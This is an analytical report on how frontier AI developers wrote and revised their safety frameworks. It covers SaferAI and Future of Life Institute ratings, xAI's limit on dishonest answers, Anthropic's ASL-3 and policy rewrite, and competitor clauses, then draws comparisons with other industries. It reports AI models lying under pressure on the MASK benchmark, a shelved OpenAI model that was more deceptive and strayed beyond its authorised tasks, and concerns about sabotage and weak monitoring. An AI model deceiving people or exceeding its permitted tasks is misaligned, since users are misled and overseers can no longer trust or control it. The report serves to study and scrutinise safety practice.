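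The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators for its domain on safety frameworks, but its own panel assigns the grades. The table adds the panel's grades from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), which are closer in time to the frameworks that SaferAI assessed.

| Company | SaferAI score | Panel's framework grade, December 2025 | Panel's framework grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
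| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |
| Alibaba | No framework | F | D- |

The panel and SaferAI agree that Anthropic and OpenAI are near the top and xAI is well below them, but they disagree about Google DeepMind. SaferAI scores Google DeepMind a point below Meta because Google DeepMind's framework relies more on discretionary wording, while the panel graded it well above Meta in December 2025 and slightly above in July 2026. The panel gave Alibaba, which has no framework, a D-, partly because reviewers credited its safety team.

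The panel can consider conduct that SaferAI deliberately ignores, but its method is harder to check. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, while SaferAI publishes its reasoning for every score.

The Future of Life Institute and SaferAI also differ on how difficult improvement would be. The institute lists steps that companies could take with "relatively modest effort", which for Anthropic include replacing qualitative thresholds with numerical ones tied to risk. Stelling and colleagues think that risk analysis may need methods that don't exist yet. Both can be partly right, because a developer can easily write a requirement that attackers get past its safeguards less than 1% of the time, but showing that 1% is low enough requires an estimate of the remaining harm.

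SaferAI's scores are already somewhat out of date. Anthropic (2026) replaced its top-scoring framework with a third version in February 2026, after the assessment had closed. SaferAI updated its public ratings in July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. The panel's grade for Anthropic's framework rose between its two editions, even though the new version dropped a promise to pause development unilaterally.

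### Relative and absolute grades

How good Anthropic's 34% on SaferAI's benchmark looks depends on the comparison. It is the highest score among the twelve companies, but it is 63% of the peer ceiling and about a third of the full benchmark. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* provides an easier standard, drawn from companies' own policies. Six of the twelve would get full marks on it, while the twelve average 19% on SaferAI's benchmark.

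A relative grade also depends on who counts as a peer. Stelling and colleagues name six companies that had promised a framework but not published one. Counting each as zero would lower the median from 18% to 13.5% and leave the peer ceiling at 54%. A standard set at the median would then be easier to meet because some companies had not published a framework.

The peer ceiling can still fall when a single company weakens its framework. G42 is the only one of the twelve companies with a well-developed management risk committee. If G42 dropped that committee from its framework, the ceiling would fall by about one point, and a regulator using the ceiling as a moving standard would then expect less of every developer.

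A fixed list of a given year's best practices would prevent this, but it would omit anything no company had tried, such as a numerical risk tolerance. Someone would have to add those items for reasons other than current practice. SaferAI used the principles of older industries, and the Future of Life Institute used its panel's judgement. Developers can dispute either choice, but they can't lower the standard by weakening their own frameworks.

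## How developers changed thresholds and tests as their models approached them

SaferAI scored each framework as it stood on one date, but companies can rewrite their frameworks. A limit protects nobody if the company loosens it just before it would apply. Economic theory predicts that developers will do this when compliance becomes expensive. Testing this prediction requires the wording of each limit, the date it changed, and the test results of the model it governed at the time.

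### xAI's limit on dishonest answers

MASK tests whether a model will lie under pressure. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built it from 1,500 examples, 1,000 of them public. Each example combines a request that gives the model a reason to state something false with neutral questions about the same fact. The model's "belief" is the answer it gives consistently to the neutral questions. An answer under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts that belief. Evasive answers don't count as lies.

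In February 2025 xAI (2025) published a draft framework that suggested models should lie in less than 50% of cases on MASK. Eight of the ten leading models whose scores Ren and colleagues listed a month later were already below that limit, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was lowest at 26.6%. But xAI's own Grok 2 lied in 63% of cases, so the company hadn't set the limit at that model's score.

The limit became official on 20 August 2025, when xAI (2025) replaced the draft with a finished framework. The same day, xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) reported a score of 43%. The limit came too late to affect Grok 4's release in July, which Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*.

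The February draft had also suggested limits for tests of dangerous knowledge and skills. The table compares them with the scores xAI later published for Grok 4.

| Test | Example limit, February 2025 | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lying under pressure (MASK) | 50% | 43% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 15% | 60% |
| Hazardous biology knowledge | 65% | 87% |
| Finding errors in lab protocols | 20% | 47% |
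| Repairing lab protocols | 50% | 76% |
| Hacking challenges | 30% | 43% |
| Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 79% |

The August framework kept only the limit in this table that Grok 4 met. However, Grok 4's scores on dangerous abilities can't be compared directly with the February limits, because they come from tests with the safeguards removed. xAI offered the February figures as examples and seems to have meant them for models with safeguards switched on, since it noted in the draft that GPT-4 already exceeded both limits on hazardous knowledge. The August framework also added a requirement that a model answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, which measures the safeguards more directly than an exam does.

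xAI's change in wording is harder to defend. In February, it wrote that safeguards "are adequate only if" the model's results were within the limits. By August, it had written that the need for certain safeguards "may depend on" those results. Both versions let xAI release a model if its expected benefits outweighed the risk that a test had identified.

The next table follows the MASK limit through xAI's later releases.

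| Model | Date of model card | Dishonest answers | Limit in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% | 50% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% | 50% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | 50% |
| Grok 4.20 | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified test | 50% |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 1.9%, with new grading | None stated |

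Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded the limit six days after xAI adopted it. xAI wrote in its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it intended the model for programming and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. That is a reasonable argument for a separate limit for coding models, but the framework had no such limit, and xAI acknowledged in the same card that the model could serve as a general-purpose chat model.

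The limit put little pressure on xAI to make Grok 4 Fast more honest, since the model already passed. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reports that adding a few sentences telling the model to answer truthfully cut dishonest answers from 47% to 21% when the model reasoned first. Without reasoning, the rate fell from 63% to 54%, still above the limit. The card's results section says xAI didn't include such an instruction in the deployed version, but another passage implies that it did. A limit of 30% would have given xAI a reason to settle whether the deployed version included the instruction.

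In November 2025, xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* reported a score of 49% for the reasoning version, one point below the 50% limit. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about three points either way, so the test couldn't show that the model's underlying rate was below 50%. Grading errors add to the uncertainty. When Ren and colleagues checked 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time.

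xAI (2025) kept the limit in December, in a version written to comply with California's SB 53. The following April, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reported a large improvement, to 27%. Then the framework that xAI (2026) adopted on 30 June dropped the figures for both dishonesty and restricted questions. It relies instead on risk tiers, safety margins and "an overall judgment" of the evidence. Grok's most recent score was well below the limit by then, so xAI probably didn't remove the number to rescue a model that was about to fail.

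Critics had doubted the limit from the start. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a LessWrong post, argued that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". If that is right, even a 5% limit would have done little to prevent people from losing control of AI, the danger xAI cited it for. The framework didn't estimate how likely disaster was at a given rate of lying, so there was no basis for choosing 50% over 10% or 80%.

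### Anthropic's security standard and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic organised the early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which are sets of safeguards for increasingly dangerous models. ASL-3 was meant for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training to make biological or chemical weapons. Its security standard specified which attackers Anthropic had to stop from stealing the model's weights.

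Until May 2025, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard required protection against theft of model weights by the company's own employees. It excluded state-backed groups that specifically targeted the company, for instance by compromising an insider. On 14 May, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3.

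Anthropic treated the change as minor. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard just before it had to meet it. He also pointed out that outsiders didn't know how many employees had this kind of access. The exclusion was narrow if it applied to 5% of staff, but if it applied to 40%, the standard no longer covered a large share of the people best placed to steal a model.

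The timing supports Greenblatt's reading. The change may also have made the text more realistic, because it is very hard to stop a determined employee from stealing weights they need access to for their job. A company that finds it has promised too much can reasonably say so. But a theft is no less harmful because it is hard to prevent. Anthropic did publish a marked-up copy of the new version, so critics could see which words had changed.

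A second dispute concerned Anthropic's promise, in its 2023 policy, to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* argued that the company broke this promise with Claude Opus 4, and reported that a spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated. The accusation is only partly right. The policy in force in May 2025 did specify the abilities that would trigger ASL-4, and Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 for them before release. But Anthropic hadn't yet fully set out the safeguards ASL-4 would require.

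### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

The 2025 text described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" adequate safeguards were in place. In practice, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, this meant Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards for the next level in place before a model reached it.

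On 24 February 2026, nineteen days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic replaced this structure. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of safety work and regular risk reports, with provisions for external review. An appendix covers commitments that depend on competitors. Time magazine reported that Anthropic would match or exceed its rivals' safety efforts, and that it would delay development if it both considered itself the leader in the AI race and judged the risk of catastrophe significant.

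Anthropic announced the rewrite as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. It mainly argued that a company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone and that governments had been slow to act. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time that a pause by Anthropic wouldn't help anyone if its competitors carried on.

A cautious developer that stops may lose customers and influence over policy to less cautious ones, but that was equally true in 2023, when the company made the promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR develop the original idea, says that one aim was to create "forcing functions". A company that can't proceed without a safeguard has an urgent reason to build it, and that reason is weaker once the company may proceed anyway.

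Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told Time that abandoning fixed thresholds could let danger grow gradually, without any single moment that sets off an alarm. Outsiders could ask under the old policy whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether the matching safeguards were in place, but under the new one they must judge a long argument about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

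The rewrite came when Anthropic was finding it hard to show that its models were below the next thresholds, which fits the prediction that developers loosen their rules when compliance becomes burdensome. The timing doesn't prove the prediction, since the company also took on new duties to publish risk reports and seek outside review. However, Anthropic often revises the policy that contains those duties. By 8 July, it had issued four further versions in under five months, as many revisions as in the policy's first two and a half years.

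### Competitor clauses

Anthropic's appendix is one form of competitor clause. The reasoning behind such clauses is sound but incomplete. If criminals can get the same dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, one company's safeguards prevent less harm but cost just as much.

| Developer | When the clause applies | What the developer may do | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, since April 2025 | A rival develops or releases a model with "High" or "Critical" abilities without comparable safeguards | Adjust its own safeguards for that ability | Confirm the facts rigorously, find no meaningful rise in overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |
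| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of its own | None as specific as OpenAI's |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | Another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |

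The thresholds in Meta's 2025 framework depend on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model can be rated less risky because another company has released an equally dangerous one.

Suppose two developers, A and B, each have safeguards of strength 10 and a clause that lets them lower those safeguards to one point above a less careful rival's. If each knows how strong the other's safeguards are, neither can lower its own, because it would have to stay above 10. But companies keep many safeguards secret. If each developer underestimates its rival's strength by two points, both may conclude that the clause lets them weaken their safeguards.

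| Move | What the developer believes | Its new strength |
|---|---|---|
| A moves first | B is at 8 | 9 |
| B responds | A is at 7 | 8 |
| A responds | B is at 6 | 7 |
| B responds | A is at 5 | 6 |

Each developer believes it is still the more careful of the two. After four moves, A has fallen from 10 to 7 and B from 10 to 6, although neither was careless at the start.

OpenAI's conditions would stop this sequence if the company followed them strictly. It must rigorously confirm that the rival lacks comparable safeguards, and an honest check would show A that B was at 10. OpenAI also promises to share information supporting its claim to be more protective. Google DeepMind's wording includes no such conditions, so a general impression that the field was falling behind could be enough.

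Even with OpenAI's clause, the least careful company with a sufficiently capable model can lower the standard for the others. If a third developer releases an equally capable model with safeguards of strength 4, A and B could both cite it and drop to 5, since each only has to be more protective than the developer it cites.

The condition on overall risk should then limit the damage, but its effect depends on the starting point. Suppose the careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe to 2%. A's cut would raise it to 2.2%, and A decides that this isn't a meaningful increase. B then measures its own cut from 2.2%. If five developers each add 0.2 percentage points this way, the chance reaches 3%, which is 50% higher than A's starting point. The condition would work better if each developer had to count every cut made since the first release.

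Developers must announce the change, which gives customers, journalists and officials a chance to object. A company that has signed the European code also can't use its own framework to escape the AI Act. California's law offers less protection, because a developer that lowers its safeguards under a clause already in its framework is still following the framework.

### When a test can no longer rule out a dangerous ability

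Once a model answers nearly every question on a biology exam correctly, the developer can no longer use the exam to rule out that the model could help a beginner make a weapon. The high score doesn't show that the model could do this either, so the developer has to decide what to do next.

One response is to apply stronger safeguards without first establishing that the model needs them. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. It had concluded from its tests that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3. It could no longer conclude this for Opus 4, although it hadn't established that the model had crossed the threshold either. Anthropic writes in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it used the higher standard early so that it could refine the protections before it needed them. It had begun preparing while Sonnet 3.7 was its latest model (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*,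 2025). OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability without definitive evidence that it did.

The developer can also build a harder test. By August 2026, xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) included an open-ended version of a laboratory test that Grok had taken as multiple choice. Open answers are harder to guess and closer to real work. But a harder test takes time to write and check, and the next model may master it within months. Trials with real beginners stay informative for longer but take even more time, and the company has to decide whether to release the model while it waits for the results.

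The remaining response is to rely on judgement, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. One of the company's thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. The model had reached the top of most of the automated tests for this, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. None thought the model could replace such a researcher within three months, even with better supporting tools.

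Staff who use a model every day know things that tests don't capture, but there were only 16 of them, and they were judging their own employer's product. Anthropic described ruling out the threshold as "increasingly difficult" for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It therefore began writing reports on the risk that its models would sabotage its work, which its policy would have required if a model had crossed the threshold. Like the security measures for Claude Opus 4, this was a precaution, but it demanded less, because that threshold required a written argument about risk and no security beyond ASL-3.

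xAI's judgements about Grok 4.20 relied more directly on other models. Its success rate on hacking challenges rose to 53%, from Grok 4's 43%. xAI concluded that the model didn't substantially increase cybersecurity risk because it "does not exceed the current frontier of capabilities". This anchors the evaluation bar to competitors' results. If every company used it, all their models could improve at hacking together, and only the one in front would ever fail.

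The same card includes a judgement that the evidence no longer supported. xAI wrote that Grok 4.20 did worse than human experts on a test of genetic cloning, but it scored 67% against the experts' 60%. The claim had been true of Grok 4.1, which scored 46%, and the wording is almost identical in both models' cards.

METR examined a judgement of this kind in its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm by pursuing goals their developers didn't intend was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, but it based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

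METR also wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for outside review, since the published report alone would have given readers a more favourable view. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the case, and a company whose methods might miss the change could go on reporting that the risk is low.

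### A company that held a model back

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

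OpenAI's decision not to release the model is the strongest evidence against the view that developers always adjust a standard to fit their models, because OpenAI controlled the standard, had a product nearly ready and faced intense competition. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. xAI had faced a similar choice over a less prominent model in August 2025 and released it.

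Commercial interest may explain part of OpenAI's decision. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a poor product as well as a dangerous one, and a public failure would have been expensive after the summer's hacking incidents. The delay was also fairly short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A harder test would be a well-behaved model that customers badly want but that could help someone build a weapon. Most of the harm would then fall on people who aren't customers, and a delay could last until the company had built better safeguards.

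Anthropic's early use of ASL-3 is similarly limited as evidence. The company took on a real burden to protect Claude Opus 4 before it had shown that the protection was necessary, but it had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard the week before. Applying a standard early is cautious, but the standard's requirements can still be lenient.

### Correcting a bad threshold and lowering a good one

A company that never changed its thresholds or tests would be stuck with its early mistakes, such as limits that harmless models trigger and tests that measure the wrong thing. But a company that wants to weaken a good threshold can also call the change a correction, so outsiders need a way to tell whether it is one.

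A stated risk tolerance would help readers tell whether a company that raises a threshold is correcting it or lowering its standard. For example, a company might accept a 0.1% yearly chance of a certain disaster and require strong safeguards once a model scores 60% on a biology test. If trials with beginners then show that the risk is only 0.01% at a score of 60% and reaches 0.1% at 75%, raising the threshold to 75% is a correction, because the company still accepts the same risk. If the trials had shown nothing new and the company had moved the threshold to 90%, where the risk was 1%, it would have lowered its standard by accepting ten times as much risk.

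Stelling and colleagues say that tolerances make a weakening of standards visible. All twelve companies in their study scored below 25% on defining a tolerance. They also found that some commitments had weakened without clear justification, and that outsiders can't easily tell adaptation from weakening when a company publishes no record of its changes and the reasons for them.

Without a tolerance, the next best evidence is whether the company replaced the protection it removed. xAI has a good case for calling its move from exam scores to a limit on answering dangerous questions a correction, since the new limit addressed the same danger more directly. It doesn't have a good case for its removal of both remaining numbers in June 2026, because it didn't replace them with other figures. Anthropic also removed a protection when it excluded insiders with access to model weights from the threats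 its standard covered. That change would be a correction only if the company had learned that theft by these employees was less likely or less harmful than it had believed, and the difficulty of stopping them isn't evidence of that.

The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy is harder to classify, but it is better to call it a lowering of the standard, even if it was honest and the new reports turn out to be useful. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to pause if it couldn't achieve some safeguards alone. The company may well have been right that it couldn't, but it changed the rule without finding that the danger was smaller.

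Changes to a test need the same scrutiny as changes to a limit. For Grok 4.6, xAI changed the grading of MASK so that an answer no longer counts as a lie when the model is obviously playing a role. This is sensible, because an actor reading a false line isn't lying. But Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 both score below 2% under the new grading, so a limit of 50% would now be far too loose. A company that corrects a test should tighten the limit to match. It should also regrade its older models by the new method, so that outsiders can see how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from the grading. xAI regraded Grok 4.5 but not Grok 4.1, which had passed the original test by a single point.

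## Evidence from other industries and from the courts

AI safety standards are too new for anyone to have measured how much harm they prevent. Other industries have longer records, and researchers have estimated the effects of some of their standards. For almost a century, American courts have also had to decide whether a company is careful enough if it does what its competitors do.

### The ozone treaty

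In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. Developed countries had to halve their consumption from 1986 levels by 1998, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*.

*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested whether the cuts of the late 1980s went beyond what countries would have chosen without cooperating. In theory, if each country makes only the cut that suits it, given what the others do, cuts should rise with national income in nearly a straight line. Murdoch and Sandler found this pattern after allowing for differences such as political freedom. An earlier paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch, 1994), had concluded that the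 treaty "may be more symbolic than a true instance of cooperation". The same method gave a different result for a European treaty on sulphur, so it doesn't make every treaty look symbolic.

The finding depends on disputed data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates that overstated countries' cuts, and that the estimation method seemed to create the link with income. The linear relationship disappeared when he used the figures that countries reported to the United Nations. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers had only the older figures to act on. That may explain what governments believed about one another's cuts, but it is a weaker defence of the figures for their own. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of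 International Environmental Agreements*, compared estimated emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did have an effect. It therefore remains unsettled whether the first targets merely codified existing plans.

Measuring cuts against 1986 output may also have rewarded countries for producing more beforehand. A country that made 120 tons that year instead of 100 could keep making 60 tons instead of 50. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) estimated how producers responded to each other's output. For each extra ton made in the United States, producers elsewhere added 1.06 tons before 1975, 1.69 tons from 1975 to 1982, and 1.78 tons from 1983 to 1987. The paper attributes about 200,000 extra tons to strategic behaviour in the years before the treaty, roughly 1% of all CFCs ever made.

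Most of that change came before negotiations on binding limits began, when the United States had banned non-essential aerosols and foreign producers were taking over its markets. The 200,000-ton figure includes this earlier change because it compares behaviour in 1983–87 with behaviour before 1975. The evidence that producers inflated their baselines is therefore suggestive at best.

Governments tightened the treaty quickly. In 1990 developed countries agreed to stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996. A country that could originally have kept half its consumption in 1998 now had to reach zero two years earlier. Compliance was also becoming easier. As Auffhammer and colleagues recount, scientists found firm evidence of the damage soon after the treaty was signed, companies found substitutes, and the leading producer, Du Pont, announced in 1988 that it would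 stop making CFCs. The treaty gave governments a text to amend, but these discoveries probably explain much of why they later set stricter targets.

### The chemical industry's code

American chemical companies created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt its codes, which contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. One code required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without saying how much, so a company could have met it by using less office paper. Members assessed their own progress, and the association had never expelled one for falling short.

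King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care program with non-members from 1987 to 1996. They used emission reports from 3,606 plants, weighted each chemical by its toxicity, and measured each plant against others of similar size in the same line of business. Members started out dirtier than comparable companies. In two of the four statistical models, they then improved more slowly than non-members, and in the other two there was no significant difference. Those two models can detect an effect only at the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The results give no sign that joining helped, though they don't firmly establish that it did harm.

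The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members' emissions fell faster after 1990, while members' continued to fall at their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest, as one explanation, that the programme drew outside pressure towards companies that hadn't joined. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully. The study didn't measure other aims of the codes, such as preventing accidents.

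The nuclear industry's programme had a better reputation. It too relied on an industry association, but it covered fewer companies and was backed by a government regulator. The association twice gave the regulator its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders" who can check what companies do.

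The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quotes the chemical industry's reply that it had replaced Responsible Care's old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King cites a federal report that credits the study with a direct role in improving Responsible Care. A published comparison of members and non-members can therefore lead an industry to strengthen a weak standard, even if the standard has no penalties.

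### Automatic braking in American cars

Automatic emergency braking slows a car when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver doesn't react enough. In March 2016, twenty carmakers with more than 99% of the American market promised to make it standard. The federal road safety agency, NHTSA, had negotiated the pledge alongside the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. Eight years later, NHTSA issued a binding rule for the same technology.

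| | 2016 pledge | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle ahead | Cut speed by 10 mph in a test at 12 or 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both | Avoid contact at up to 62 mph |
| Pedestrians | Not covered | Detection in daylight and darkness |
| Deadline for most vehicles | September 2022 | September 2029, which NHTSA proposes to move to September 2031 |

A car that approached a stationary target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 would have met the pledge. According to IIHS (2016), this level matched systems that were already reducing crashes. The technology was therefore proven, but many new cars didn't yet have it.

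Carmakers kept their pledge to put automatic emergency braking on nearly all their light-duty vehicles. Half of them did so early, according to IIHS's *10 automakers fulfill automatic emergency braking pledge ahead of schedule*. Stellantis had the system on 43% of its vehicles in 2021 and on more than 95% a year later (IIHS, *Three more automakers fulfill pledge to make autobrake nearly universal*). The last five carmakers, including General Motors and Porsche, finished in the year to August 2023 (IIHS, *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light-duty vehicles*, 2023). Such large jumps around the deadline suggest that the pledge changed what the slowest companies did.

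Automotive Fleet's *Automakers fulfill autobrake pledge for light duty vehicles* reports the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's estimate that the pledge would prevent 42,000 crashes and 20,000 injuries by 2025. The institute had helped arrange the pledge. Its original forecast compared the pledge with a regulation taking effect in 2025, the earliest date NHTSA considered realistic. If a rule could have taken effect sooner, or if carmakers would have added the brakes anyway, the pledge prevented fewer crashes than estimated.

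The pledge also helped prevent a rule. Consumer groups had petitioned for one in January 2016, and the Center for Auto Safety (2016), one of the petitioners, accused NHTSA of negotiating with the industry "behind closed doors" to avoid it. NHTSA rejected the petition a year later. It said it had already taken significant steps to encourage the technology while leaving room for innovation, according to the summary in Justia's *Department of Transportation January 25, 2017* (2017). *NHTSA no need to mandate automatic emergency braking* links the decision directly to the carmakers' promise.

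Congress ordered a rule on automatic emergency braking in 2021. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, NHTSA credited the pledge with putting braking systems in about 90% of new light vehicles in 2022. But it found that the vast majority of deaths and injuries happen above 25 mph, beyond the speeds the pledge covered. It estimated that the rule would save at least 362 lives a year. NHTSA also doubted that the market would spread pedestrian detection as quickly, because it protects pedestrians rather than the people in the car.

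Carmakers that had fulfilled the pledge fought the rule. Traffic Technology Today reported that their trade association called one of the rule's requirements "practically impossible" with available technology. The association sued in January 2025. Consumer Reports' *Auto industry group sues to stop lifesaving automatic emergency braking rule* replied that NHTSA had already shown the required level to be feasible. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) reports that the court has put the case on hold.

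On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying the automatic emergency braking mandate by two years. In *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, the agency explained that 2025 models still had difficulty avoiding contact consistently at high speed and in low light. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) reports that safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. The proposal is open for comment, so the 2029 deadline still stands.

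It is hard to say whether the public would have been better off with a rule from the start. A rule written in 2017 could have covered higher speeds years earlier, but NHTSA says the technology was much less mature then, so the rule might have been little stricter than the pledge. The clearest loss is that the pledge did not require carmakers to improve once they had met it.

### The Clean Air Act's best 12%

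In 1990 the US Congress told the EPA to start from what the cleanest plants achieve when it sets limits on toxic air pollutants. Until then, the Clean Air Act had required the EPA to base these limits on health risk, with an ample margin of safety, and in twenty years the agency had regulated only seven such pollutants. Now, for an industry with at least 30 plants, the limit for existing plants must be at least as strict as the average of the best-performing 12%. In smaller industries the EPA uses the best five plants. New plants must match the best similar plant.

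An invented industry has 50 plants of equal size. The best 12%, or six plants, emit 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 6 grams per ton of product, an average of 4. Of the other 44, ten emit 8 grams, twenty emit 12 and fourteen emit 20. The table shows what happens if every plant above a limit cuts its emissions exactly to that limit.

| Limit set at | Grams per ton | Plants that must improve | Fall in total emissions |
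|---|---|---|---|
| The median plant | 12 | 14 | 18% |
| The average of the best 12% | 4 | 46 | 68% |
| The best plant | 2 | 49 | 84% |

Even two of the six best plants emit more than the average. The EPA usually sets the limit somewhat above that average, because a plant that averages 4 grams will exceed 4 grams on some days.

The EPA can't use cost as a reason to relax this minimum, which is based on existing practice. It can require more after considering cost, and within eight years it must check whether the remaining risk calls for a tighter limit.

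Plants emit several pollutants, which raises the same difficulty as SaferAI's peer ceiling. Suppose one plant is best at controlling mercury and another at controlling acid gases. If the EPA sets each limit separately, there may be no plant that already meets both. Companies objected to this method, but a federal appeals court upheld it in a 2016 case about industrial boilers.

The EPA's 2012 limits on mercury from power plants show both the gains from a standard and the difficulty of measuring those gains. By the EPA's count, the plants' mercury emissions fell by 86% between 2010 and 2017, the period in which the limits took effect. Cheap natural gas was also closing coal plants in those years, so the limits may not explain the whole drop. The EPA had forecast costs of $9.6 billion a year and benefits of $37 billion to $90 billion a year. Nearly all of those benefits were expected to come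 from reducing fine particles, which the pollution-control equipment also removes, rather than mercury. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency should have considered cost before deciding to regulate these plants at all.

### Japan's Top Runner programme

Japan's Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, sets energy efficiency targets for products such as cars, refrigerators and air conditioners. Officials start from the most efficient model on sale, allow for expected technical progress, and give manufacturers several years to reach the target. The target applies to the average efficiency of the units a company sells. If 60% of a manufacturer's sales have an efficiency of 110 and 40% have an efficiency of 80, its average is 98, so it would miss a target of 100 even though most of the units it sells exceed it.

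According to government figures, air conditioners became 67.8% more efficient between 1997 and 2004, when officials had forecast 66.1%, and refrigerators became 55.2% more efficient between 1998 and 2004, when officials had forecast 30.5%. The large gap for refrigerators could mean that the programme worked well, that the target was easy, or that refrigerators were improving quickly anyway.

The programme also encouraged carmakers to make cars heavier, because Japan allowed heavier cars to use more fuel, with the limit rising in steps by weight. The economists Koichiro Ito and James Sallee found that carmakers had added weight to about a tenth of models, some 110 kilograms on average, to qualify for an easier target. The extra weight wasted fuel and made the cars more dangerous to other people in a crash.

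### Evidence of companies holding back

Economic theory predicts that a company will hold back an improvement if regulators would then require it of everyone. A company that does this alone leaves little public record, so the best evidence comes from cases where companies allegedly did it together.

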